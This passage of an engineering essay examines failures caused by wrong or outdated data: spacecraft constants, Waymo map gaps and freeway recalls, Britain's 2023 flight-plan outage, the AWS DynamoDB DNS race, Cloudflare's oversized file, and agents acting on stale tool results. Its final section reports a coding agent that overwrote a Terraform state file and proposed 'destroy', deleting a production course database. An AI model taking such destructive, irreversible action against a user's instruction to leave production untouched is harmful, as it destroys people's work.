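| The same Analex office checked ranges and formats | Flight values | The constant was within range, and the table used for comparison contained the same error |
| Analex's Cleveland office verified the design | Design values | These included the correct constant |

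Lockheed Martin's laboratory could have used the flight values, but its engineers did not know this because the knowledge had been lost during company mergers. Analex's Denver engineers thought their simulation would not test the filter properly. After the accident, both groups found that simulating with the flight values would have revealed the error.

The quality staff had also rated producing the constants as low risk because it had not caused problems on earlier launches. Leveson criticises the lack of a hazard analysis, which could have identified the constants as critical and led to stricter controls on typing them in.

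### The warnings on the launch pad

A rocket on its launch pad turns with the Earth, so its gyroscopes should measure a small, known rotation. The launch team could use this to check the filter independently. About a week before launch, Lockheed Martin staff at Cape Canaveral noticed that the roll rates were much lower than expected and could not explain why.

On Friday 23 April a guidance engineer left a voicemail for the head of the control group in Denver and emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday. The head and the engineer who had specified the filter's values heard the message and called the supervisor after he returned. The head and the supervisor decided that the change was an expected result of loading the new flight file. Nobody in Denver asked to see the measurements or spoke to the guidance engineer who had reported them.

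On launch day another engineer saw the low rates and ran a test of the gyroscopes. The test program filtered the gyroscopes' readings with default constants instead of the ones in the flight file, so it reported that they were sensing the Earth's rotation correctly. A third engineer noticed the low rate as the service tower rolled back, but had no reference value to compare it with and no instructions to review the data.

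These people had evidence of the error when stopping would only have delayed the launch. After liftoff there was little chance of recovery. Leveson notes that even if the flight software had detected the bad roll rate, engineers might not have been able to give it a safe response.

### Testing the numbers that fly

Both errors came from manual data entry, but a simple check that would have caught one could have missed the other. The range check missed the Titan's misplaced decimal point, which a computer comparison with the correct design value would have found. On Hitomi, comparing the two tools' tables would not have revealed the error, because the operator had copied the minus signs accurately, but a rule against negative coefficients would have caught it.

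Simulation with the actual flight values would have caught both errors. When JAXA later simulated Hitomi's safe mode with the uploaded coefficients, the satellite spun faster until its panels would have broken off. Engineers had simulated the control system with the boom folded before launch, but those tests could not validate coefficients an operator calculated afterward.

Hitomi's operators had hours to notice the slow turn, but only about half an hour passed between the switch to thrusters and the breakup. The next scheduled contact was at 16:40. The operators could not have relied on correcting a faulty safe mode from the ground, so the safe mode had to work without their intervention.

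The backup equipment protected Hitomi against a broken gyroscope or computer, but not against wrong thruster coefficients. The Titan's recovery had a similar weakness, because the software commanding the small thrusters to stop the tumbling was still receiving the false roll rate. A fallback needs data that engineers have tested separately, or a way to detect that its actions are having the wrong effect. Hitomi's software could have used the gyroscopes to detect that the satellite was spinning faster after a command to slow down, and then stopped firing the thrusters. Hitomi would still have been short of power, but it might have held together until the next contact.

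## Driverless cars and errors in their maps

Hitomi's software rejected the star tracker readings that could have corrected it. The software in a driverless car constantly has to make similar decisions, because the car's sensors observe the same road that its stored map describes. When the two disagree, the software has to choose which to act on. In 2024 a gap in the map contributed to a crash by a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and it is still unknown whether wrong map data played a part.

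### What the map holds

A driverless car's high-definition map records each lane of a road, often to within about ten centimetres, whereas a phone's navigation map can represent the road as a line with a name. The high-definition map also shows road edges, crossings, stop lines, traffic lights, speed limits and which lanes connect at a junction. Operators can add temporary closures, but these need updating far more often than the rest of the map.

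The car works out where it is by matching what its sensors detect nearby against a stored map. Satellite positioning alone can be several metres off, enough to place the car in the wrong lane. The sensors are usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They also detect things the map cannot contain, such as pedestrians and other vehicles. The planning software then chooses a path that follows the mapped lanes and avoids the detected objects.

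| Map entry | What the sensors can detect | What can happen if the entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lane lines | Clear paint, but not paint under snow | The car drives in the wrong place |
| Road edge | A raised kerb, but perhaps not an edge level with the road | The car hits something beside the road |
| Speed limit | A sign, while it is in view | The car drives too fast or too slowly |
| Lane closure | Cones and signs, once the car is near | The car enters the closure, or avoids an open road |

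There is no general rule for whether a car should follow its map or its sensors when they conflict. Designers usually let a detected obstacle override a map that shows clear road, because a collision is worse than an unnecessary stop. They rely more on the map for things the sensors detect poorly, such as a speed limit whose sign was a kilometre back. Closures are difficult because a few cones may leave gaps wide enough to drive through, so the software has to recognise that the cones close the lane as well as avoid hitting them.

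### The pole in the Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car on its way to collect a passenger in Phoenix, Arizona, hit a wooden telephone pole at 8 mph as it pulled over in an alley. Nobody was hurt. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the alley had poles on both sides, at road level rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles.

Waymo reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that a car could hit a pole if four things were true at once:

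- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The car's perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example while it was pulling over.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing does not define the damage score. The score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that a car does not swerve for a plastic bag. The software must have detected the pole to score it, so the car had independent evidence that the way was blocked. The software gave that evidence too little weight, even though stopping in the alley would have had almost no downside.

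Like the missing speed restrictions in Wales, the missing edge gave the vehicle more freedom than it should have had. Waymo said it updated the map to ensure that it met the company's specifications near poles, which suggests that those specifications already called for an edge there. The edge may have been easy to leave out because there was no kerb, though the filing does not explain the omission.

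Because the crash required all four conditions, correcting either the map or the score would have prevented it. Waymo corrected both, so if the map still lacks an edge somewhere or the software still scores a pole too low, the other correction can help.

The recall covered 672 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. The company updated their software between 29 May and 3 June, and every car was using the new map by 6 June, so the fix was complete when Waymo filed the report on 10 June. The map work had taken about two weeks. That is fast enough for a pole that will stand for decades, but too slow for a lane closure that may last a single night.

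### The freeway closures of 2026

Thirteen Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The first six incidents were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that had been planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

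On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The update was supposed to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started to resume freeway operations on 25 June.

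In the autumn, cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV cited three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. It also cited a car that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. A better map would not have helped in the second case, because the patrol vehicles were moving.

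The DMV dates the Burlingame incident to 5 November, while the recall dates its last three entries to 9 November. These may be the same three cars. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. If the recall's date is right, three cars entered a closure three days after that update.

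Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued operating on city streets. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the freeway events caused no collisions or injuries. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

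Waymo's overall safety record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes. Potter also cites this figure in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The comparison ended before the autumn incidents, and the figure would not include a car that drove through a closure without injuring anyone, so Waymo's cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still handle closures badly.

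### Was stale closure data involved?

The public record does not establish the cause of the spring incidents. A stored map becomes outdated when a crew closes a lane it shows as open, but Waymo may also have had a current list of closures. Investigators would need to know whether each closure was on such a list, when the car last received the list, and whether the planning software used it. The federal filing on the incidents includes none of this information, and its field for the cause is blank.

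Waymo said the defect was that its cars failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Wrong priorities are a flaw in the algorithm that better closure data would not necessarily correct. The November recall seems to concern a similar fault, since Wilkins quotes an official description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

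The Phoenix incidents are the most likely to have involved bad data, because the closures were planned and information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo might not have received that information, might have recorded the wrong ramp or time, or might have had a correct entry that the software did not act on. Part of the remedy was a change in operations to "better identify" planned construction zones. This is weak evidence of a gap in the data, since Waymo could have wanted better closure data as a backup whatever the cause.

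Sensor information can also go stale. On the same day as the November freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. The software apparently stopped applying the officer's instruction when the car could no longer detect the officer.

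### Finding the errors

Software can look for map errors by using the map to predict what the sensors should detect from the car's current position, then comparing the prediction with live sensor data. If the sensors don't detect a crossing shown on the map, a crew may have removed it, but a parked lorry could also be hiding it, its paint could be worn, or the car could have misjudged its own position. Several passes by different cars help to rule out a parked lorry, but not worn paint.

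Waymo wrote in a 2020 blog post, *The Waymo Driver Handbook*, that its cars could detect a changed road, reroute, and alert both its operations centre and the rest of the fleet. These alerts work well for lasting changes. But the first car to reach a new closure still has to recognise the cones, and any car close behind may arrive before the warning does.

An operator can also use the map to keep cars away from a danger they handle badly. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because they might drive into standing water, and the interim remedy included updated maps (NHTSA, 2026).

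Examples for training software to find map errors are scarce because roads seldom change. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, built the first dataset for the task by searching more than nine months of driving by an autonomous fleet in six North American cities. The dataset contains over 7.8 million images. They trained their models mainly on artificial changes, made by editing correct maps, and found that the models could detect real changes too.

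Another approach is to rely less on the stored map. A neural network can draw a local map from the sensors as the car drives, with the stored map as an optional input. But if every stored map in its training data is correct, the network can do well in training by copying the map, and it will then copy any errors in the maps it uses on the road. Its training data needs to include examples in which the stored map is out of date and the sensors show the current road.

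In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) provide examples that each combine an outdated map, the current map and sensor data. They made the outdated maps realistic by breaking large changes into small, labelled edits to individual map elements, so a model can learn which parts to correct and which to leave alone. Models trained on these maps lost significantly less performance when they moved to real conditions than models trained on cruder artificial changes. This is evidence that realistic errors make better training material, but it does not show how a complete car would behave on meeting a closure at freeway speed.

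### Braking for nothing or driving into a closure

A car that distrusts its map brakes for nothing, and one that trusts it too far drives into closures. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million stretches of road, of which 1,000 are closed. The map lists 90% of the closures, and the sensors recognise 99%. Each also reports a false closure on one open stretch in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the results depend on the rule for treating a road as closed:

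| The car treats the road as closed if | Closures entered | Unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|
| The map lists a closure | 100 | about 10,000 |
| The sensors detect a closure | 10 | about 10,000 |
| Either one does | 1 | about 20,000 |
| Both do | 109 | about 10 |

These figures are invented, but they show why designers cannot simply choose the most cautious rule. Under the last rule, a map that shows an open road overrules the sensors, and the cars enter 109 closures. Letting either source stop the car prevents nearly all of these entries. But it prevents only nine more entries than using the sensors alone, and it adds about 10,000 unnecessary stops. That is worthwhile only if entering a closure is more than about 1,100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

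On a freeway, an unnecessary stop is dangerous too, because the driver behind may not expect it. Errors in the map and the sensors may not be independent. If a crew closes a lane in an emergency, it may not have time to announce the closure or put out all the usual signs, so the map and the sensors could both miss it.

A correct map entry matters more at higher speeds. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres per second and needs about 140 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. If its sensors recognise a road closure only 100 metres ahead, the car must brake harder or change lanes. If the closure had been on its map, the car could have taken another route several kilometres earlier.

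Designers can make false alarms less disruptive by having the car respond with something milder than a stop, such as slowing down. The software that Waymo installed in June slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which gives it more time to collect sensor data that could confirm or rule this out. The company also made its remote staff better able to help a car that has entered a construction zone. Remote help is slower, and a car still travelling at 65 mph would cover 290 metres if a person spent ten seconds looking at the scene.

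## The air traffic system that stopped when a flight plan looked wrong

On 28 August 2023, the program that prepares flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers could not resolve one plan, so it stopped processing all of them. No false data reached a controller, but more than 700,000 passengers had their flights cancelled or delayed. By contrast, a driverless car that relies on a wrong map may keep driving and enter a closed lane.

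The program belongs to NATS, the company that controls traffic in most British airspace. NATS investigated the failure, and the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to review it. The panel's findings are in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

### Finding the British part of a route

An airline's flight plan describes the route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions, and airways, which are named routes between them. Eurocontrol, which manages Europe's air traffic network, adds a longer list that includes waypoints the airline left out. It sends both versions to NATS about four hours before the aircraft is due in British airspace.

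Controllers need only the British part of the route. NATS (2023), in a preliminary report a week after the failure, described how the program extracts it:

1. It uses the longer list to find where the flight enters and leaves British airspace.
2. It finds the entry point in the airline's version.
3. It looks for the exit point in the airline's version, searching backwards from the end.
4. If the exit point is not there, it tries the next waypoint in the longer list, and continues until it finds a match.

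The last step is needed because an airline does not have to name the exit point. The extracted route may then run a little past the border, which does no harm.

### One name for two places

The plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The aircraft would enter British airspace at a waypoint called APSOV and leave it at SITET. For the last part of the route, the airline's version of the plan named an airway instead of listing the waypoints along it.

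| Waypoint, in flying order | Was the name in the airline's version? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SITET, the real exit point | No | The program tried the next waypoint |
| ETRAT | No | The program tried the next waypoint |
| DVL, at Deauville in France | Yes, but it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota | The program accepted it as the exit |
| LGL, in France | Yes | The search never got this far |

The flight's route included two places called DVL, about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The program compared only the names, so it chose the one in North Dakota as the exit from British airspace, which the flight entered from the Atlantic several hours after passing that point.

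The flight plan was valid. According to the CAA review, more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a name with another. International standards keep duplicates far apart to avoid confusion, but the program ignored that distance. At Cali, an ambiguous name had sent an airliner towards the wrong beacon. The British program did better because it detected an impossible result, a flight leaving a country's airspace before entering it. The harm came from what the program did after this plausibility check succeeded.

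NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate names. Its design guide described logic that would have ignored any duplicate before the entry point, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, accidentally left that logic out of the code. The omission had no effect on more than 15 million flight plans over five years. NATS' final report lists six conditions that a plan had to meet to trigger the fault, and testers had not tried that combination.

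### Why the backup stopped too

The program raised a critical exception, an error it could not handle. It disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. Automatic processing had stopped less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

The backup had its own hardware, power supply and data feed, which protected it against a broken computer or a lost connection. But it ran the same software, so it would fail on the same plan. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but told the panel that this was expensive to develop and test. Neither NATS nor the supplier knew of any air traffic organisation that used different software in its backup for flight plans.

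Restarting the program did not help. A separate message system kept each plan in a queue until the program confirmed that it had processed the plan. The program stopped before confirming this one, so the message system sent it again every time the two reconnected.

Staff had set up another queue to hold back new messages and thought no data was reaching the program. According to NATS, this led them to rule out a single bad plan as the cause and look for more complicated faults. The program's error log did not show which plan to remove.

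### How the stored plans ran out

The controllers' system holds plans for the next four hours, so the failure at 08:32 had no immediate effect on flights. But stored plans become outdated as aircraft change speed, height or route, and staff had to enter the changes by hand. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the program typically handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour.

NATS therefore had to limit traffic well before the four hours were up. It could delay flights leaving European airports, but not those already in the air or leaving from other continents.

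| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops |
| 11:00 | NATS limits British airspace to 360 flights an hour |
| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 |
| 12:32 | The stored plans run out |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

The Los Angeles flight was due at APSOV at 12:32, just as the stored plans ran out. It had been flying since early morning, so refusing its plan could not keep it out of British airspace.

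Restoring the program took almost six hours. The engineer qualified to do a full restart was on call at home because NATS planned its rosters around maintenance work, and little was scheduled for a public holiday. The engineer reached the site at 11:47. NATS did not call the supplier until 12:39, and by 12:58 the supplier had told staff how to isolate the plan.

An earlier call to the supplier might have prevented most of the disruption. The program was running again 1 hour 48 minutes after the call. At the same pace, if the call had been made at 08:59, when engineers first tried a restart, the program would have been running again by about 10:47, before the first restrictions began. This estimate is probably optimistic, because NATS engineers had already ruled out some possibilities before the actual call, which helped the supplier work faster.

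### What stopping cost

The CAA estimates that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers and delays of more than three hours affected another 95,000. At least 300,000 had shorter delays. NATS had expected 7,536 flights in British airspace that day, and 5,592 operated. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places, so some passengers did not get home until the end of the week.

NATS found no safety incidents in the air, but the stoppage harmed people on the ground. Some passengers had packed their medication in suitcases they could not reach. One disabled woman was stranded in Portugal without the wheelchair her family had booked, and several months later she had still not fully recovered.

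The panel put the total financial cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its delay targets, roughly 2% of the total, so it had little financial reason to make stopping less disruptive. The panel recommended stronger incentives. NATS objected that large liabilities might discourage staff from restricting traffic when safety required it, but the panel thought safety was too well established in the company's culture and licence for this to happen.

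### Was it right to stop?

NATS defended the shutdown on safety grounds. Controllers use flight plans to identify aircraft and keep them apart, so a false route could be dangerous. The program also could not determine whether one plan was affected or many, and maintenance mode set off an alarm that brought in an engineer.

The supplier gave another reason for not discarding a plan. Later messages about a flight amend earlier ones, so losing the first could corrupt the rest. Discarding a plan would also leave controllers without data on an aircraft that was still coming.

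These are good reasons not to guess the route or delete the plan, but they do not justify stopping all the other plans. The shutdown put hundreds of flights, instead of one, at risk of arriving without up-to-date plans. NATS kept flights safe by drastically reducing traffic.

The program could also have tried the next plan to test whether the problem was widespread. For example, it could have set aside each plan that failed and shut down only if five of the last 100 had failed. At 800 plans an hour, a fault that affected every plan would have stopped the program within about 25 seconds, but a single unusual plan would not have stopped it. This rule would miss a fault that produced wrong but believable routes, but so would the existing design, which shut down only when it detected an error.

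The panel concluded that the program should have quarantined the plan. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should not have let the backup receive data that had just stopped the main program. NATS had conceded in its preliminary report that identifying and removing the message would have been "a better way" to handle the error.

The strongest evidence that quarantine was practical came after the panel had finished its report. NATS had told the panel that the program could not have passed the plan to a person, because the error stopped it from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software with the same plan. That version detected that the result made no sense, sent the plan to staff and carried on with the others. It contained a separate check that NATS had not known about. The system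 had this check for about three years, until the supplier left it out when rewriting much of the code in 2021.

### Four ways to respond to suspect data

A system that detects a doubtful record has at least four options, and the best one depends on what else needs the record and how long people have to fix it.

| Response | Suitable when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the record and continue | Little depends on it, or a replacement will arrive soon | It contains a restriction, or describes something that will arrive anyway |
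| Set it aside for a person | Doubtful records are rare, the rest do not depend on them, and there is time to check | There are too many for people to handle |
| Use the last good data | The world changes slowly and the data's age is known | The data goes stale, or there is no earlier record |
| Stop everything | The fault may affect every record, and stopping is safe and cheap | Many people depend on the service and recovery is slow |

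Rejecting a single noisy sensor reading makes sense because the next one may arrive in a fraction of a second, but Hitomi's software showed the danger of rejecting readings indefinitely. Rejecting the data would have been wrong for the Los Angeles flight and for a speed restriction on the Cambrian line, where a missing entry let trains run faster than the restriction allowed.

Setting the plan aside was the right response in this case. Staff had four hours before the aircraft arrived, and on an ordinary day they already corrected the few plans that the program rejected. If they could enter 60 plans an hour, they could deal with up to one doubtful plan in 13 with plans coming in at 800 an hour. The program would also have to hold any later messages about the same flight so staff could process them in order.

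NATS fell back on its last good data, which gave it about two and a half hours before restrictions began. NATS said that storing more than four hours of plans would have helped little, because the older plans would have needed too many corrections. A store like this is most useful for giving engineers time to repair the fault.

Stopping everything is right when one fault casts doubt on all the data and stopping causes little disruption, as in the Hong Kong drill, where the third computer had no conflict zones. Britain's stored flight plans kept disruption low for the first two hours or so, but it then rose quickly. If designers choose this response, they also need a log that identifies the suspect record and a way to remove it before the stored data runs out.

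### What the review recommended and NATS changed

The panel made 34 recommendations, many of them about how airlines and airports treat stranded passengers. It told NATS to review how it checks its suppliers' software, which systems need different software in their backups, and whether enough skilled engineers are on site at busy times. It also asked for earlier warnings to airlines and regular rehearsals across the industry.

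Several recommendations were for the regulator, the CAA. It had not audited the 2021 rewrite, because it thought the change was unlikely to create significant safety risks. The panel said that when the CAA chooses which systems to audit, it should also consider how much airspace capacity would be lost if a system had to fall back on its emergency procedures.

The panel did not ask for enough staff to replace the program. NATS estimated that providing 80% of the program's capacity by hand would take about 200 more people and cost £10.75 million a year. The extra staff would pay for themselves only if they prevented a failure of this size every seven to nine years, and NATS warned that so much typing would introduce errors. A check that quarantines one plan would presumably cost far less.

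NATS immediately added filters to catch similar plans before they reached the program. On 19 September 2023 it installed a permanent fix, which prevents the search for an exit from going back past the entry point. It also began to review when engineers should call a supplier, and to train staff on how messages can remain in a queue.

The fix removes this cause, but another unusual plan could still fail for a different reason. After learning about the lost check, the CAA said it would work with NATS to ensure the program could keep running through errors nobody had specified in advance.

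## Cloud automation and AI agents working from outdated records

In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October 2025, a program acted on the result of a check after that result had gone out of date. The check had passed, unlike the one that stopped Britain's flight-plan program. AI agents that manage cloud systems can also act on outdated information. In February 2026, one deleted a teaching site's database after the file listing what it would delete had changed.

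### How AWS keeps its addresses up to date

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out servers, storage and databases. One of its databases, DynamoDB, holds data for customers and for many other AWS services. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back the numerical addresses of load balancers, machines that spread requests across many servers.

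The addresses change whenever AWS adds capacity or a machine fails. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many for people to maintain, so AWS automated the job. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program:

- The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan. For each endpoint, meaning each name that programs can look up, the plan lists the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get.
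- Three DNS Enactors apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates continue if one of them fails.

An Enactor picks up the latest plan, checks only once that it is newer than the plan already in use, and then applies it to each endpoint in turn. If another Enactor is updating the same endpoint, the first one keeps trying until it succeeds. The process is usually quick.

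### How an old plan emptied the record

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The table uses invented plan numbers to show what happened at DynamoDB's main endpoint for Northern Virginia.

| Step | Event | Plan in use at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 and starts work | 99 |
| 2 | A gets stuck retrying other endpoints while the Planner writes plans 101 to 150 | 99 |
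| 3 | Enactor B applies plan 150 to every endpoint | 150 |
| 4 | A reaches this endpoint and applies plan 100 | 100 |
| 5 | B's clean-up deletes plans much older than 150, including plan 100 | None |

Deleting plan 100 immediately removed all the endpoint's addresses, so programs that looked up DynamoDB in the region could not connect. The Enactors could not repair the record because deleting an active plan had left their system in a state that blocked further updates. Engineers traced the failure to DNS in 50 minutes. They had to intervene manually and had restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

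Enactor A's check was correct at step 1 but outdated by step 4, and A did not check again. Enactor B's clean-up relied on a different outdated assumption. B had just applied plan 150 everywhere, so it treated much older plans as unused. If it had looked up which plans were in use, it would have kept plan 100. The endpoint would then have had an old list of addresses, many of which probably still worked.

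The address list for a database in constant use should never be empty, although a railway's list of speed restrictions can be. A plausibility check that blocked the removal of an endpoint's last address would have caught this error.

### Why the outage lasted until the afternoon

AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after it restored the addresses. The program that manages its physical servers holds a lease on each one and has to renew it regularly, which requires DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, leases expired. When it came back, the program had so many to renew that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no set procedure for this, and its engineers didn't get all the leases renewed until 5:28 a.m.

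Customers' new virtual servers then started before their network settings had arrived. Health checks sometimes failed on machines that were working. The automation took those machines out of service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the part of the automation that was removing working machines.

During the outage, AWS's support site also blocked legitimate users because an account-data system returned invalid data. The designers had built the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond successfully, but an invalid response did not trigger the bypass.

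AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. That limit would reduce the damage from false readings even when the software cannot identify them as false.

### The gap between checking and acting

Computer scientists call the Enactor's mistake a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes its definition from a 1996 paper by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger. The error occurs when a system checks a condition, assumes it is still true, and acts after it has changed. The software tests whether the action is safe under the conditions at the time of the check, but the action has to be safe under the conditions when it is carried out. The error can therefore occur even if the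 data was accurate when the system read it.

The risk grows with the length of the gap. If a record changes at random, an average of r times an hour, the chance that it changes during a gap of t hours is 1 − e^(−rt). For a record that changes once an hour on average, this is about 0.05% over 1.7 seconds and 15% over ten minutes. A fault like the Enactors' can therefore stay hidden while the system runs quickly. It is most likely to appear when the system is slow or overloaded, which is also when other programs may be making changes to compensate.

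Engineers have several ways to deal with the gap:

- They can repeat the check just before the action, which shortens the gap but does not close it.
- They can give the result an expiry time, so that a program that has taken too long has to start again.
- They can lock the record so that nothing else changes it, though a slow program then holds up all the others.
- They can combine the check and the action in one operation, such as "replace the current plan only if it is older than this one".

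Combining the check and the action in a single operation would have suited AWS. The Enactors already used such operations to stop two of them from mixing their plans at one endpoint, but they compared the plans' ages separately, before they started. The method works only when one system controls both the check and the action, as when a database rejects an outdated update. It would not work for a car's map, because the system that checks the map does not control the crews that close lanes.

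Language-model agents leave a gap between checking information and acting on it because the model has to read one tool's result before it chooses the next call. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar, for example, and book it after somebody else has taken it. Lilienthal and Hong found such a gap in 56 of 66 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks that needed at least two tool calls.

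In the messaging tasks, the average gap between the two calls was 1.7 seconds. Combining them into one tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences only reduced the number of tasks with a risky plan from 55 to 53. The experiments used GPT-4o, an old model, but a newer one would still take some time between calls.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Wrong data can also spread through a network faster than people can work out what is happening. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 because of a file its own systems had generated. The file lists the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a web request came from a bot.

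Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers changed a database's permissions that morning, and a query that builds the file began to return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. A program rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in the network, where the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed on reading it.

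The limit was there to save memory, but it also worked as a plausibility check. As with the British flight plan, the problem was how the software responded to the check, since it could have kept using the previous file. The older version of the software did not crash but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked real visitors. This version had a smaller impact overall, but its error was harder to recognise.

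At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers initially suspected an attack. About three hours after the first errors, they stopped the automatic updates and installed an earlier file. Cloudflare said it would start checking files from its own systems as strictly as files from users.

### Terraform's record of what exists

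Terraform is a tool for building cloud systems from a written description. An engineer lists the servers, databases and networks that a system needs, and Terraform creates them. It keeps a separate record, the state file, of the real resources it manages. Three commands use this file:

- `plan` compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed.
- `apply` makes those changes.
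- `destroy` deletes the resources in the state file.

Terraform does not search a customer's account for resources that are missing from its state file. If the state file is empty, Terraform plans to build everything from scratch, even if the whole system is already running.

Such records can also become wrong when real resources drift away from their written description. *RIVA* (2026), which presents a way of using AI agents to find these errors, describes how this happens. An engineer may make an urgent fix by hand, or a bug may create a resource with some settings missing and report no error.

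### How an agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform ran on AWS and held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. He describes its deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) and in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

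On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up another website. He wanted to add it to the course platform's Terraform project so that the two could share a private network. The agent advised him to keep them separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed laptops. He thought the state file was in online storage, but it was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it began creating them before he could react. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. The agent correctly explained that, according to Terraform's records, nothing existed yet.

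So far, the mistake had produced only unnecessary duplicates. Grigorev told the agent to list the duplicates for him before deleting them, and not to touch the production system, which students were using. The agent began removing them one by one with AWS's command-line tool.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old production state file to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the current state file with the production one, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then proposed `destroy` as a cleaner and simpler way to finish, and he let it run the command.

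| State file in the folder | What it listed | What `apply` would do | What `destroy` would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on the new laptop | Nothing | Build everything again | Delete nothing |
| New file, after the interrupted `apply` | The duplicates | Finish building them | Delete the duplicates |
| Old file, from the archive | The course platform | Add the new website | Delete the course platform |

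The command deleted the database, the private network, the servers' management system and the load balancers. The state file that caused this identified the course platform's real resources accurately enough for Terraform to delete them. The agent and Grigorev were mistaken about what the file described, much as the crew at Cali selected a real beacon that was not the one they wanted.

The missing file therefore caused the deletion only indirectly. It led to the duplicates, which led to the clean-up and to the arrival of the old file. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before it, assuming the folder still held the new state file.

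### How Grigorev got the data back

AWS had made a backup of the database every night, but deleting the database also deleted those backups. Grigorev had not known this.

Grigorev upgraded his AWS support contract, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff found a copy that customers could not see, and AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev says that without this copy, students' work from older courses would have been permanently lost.

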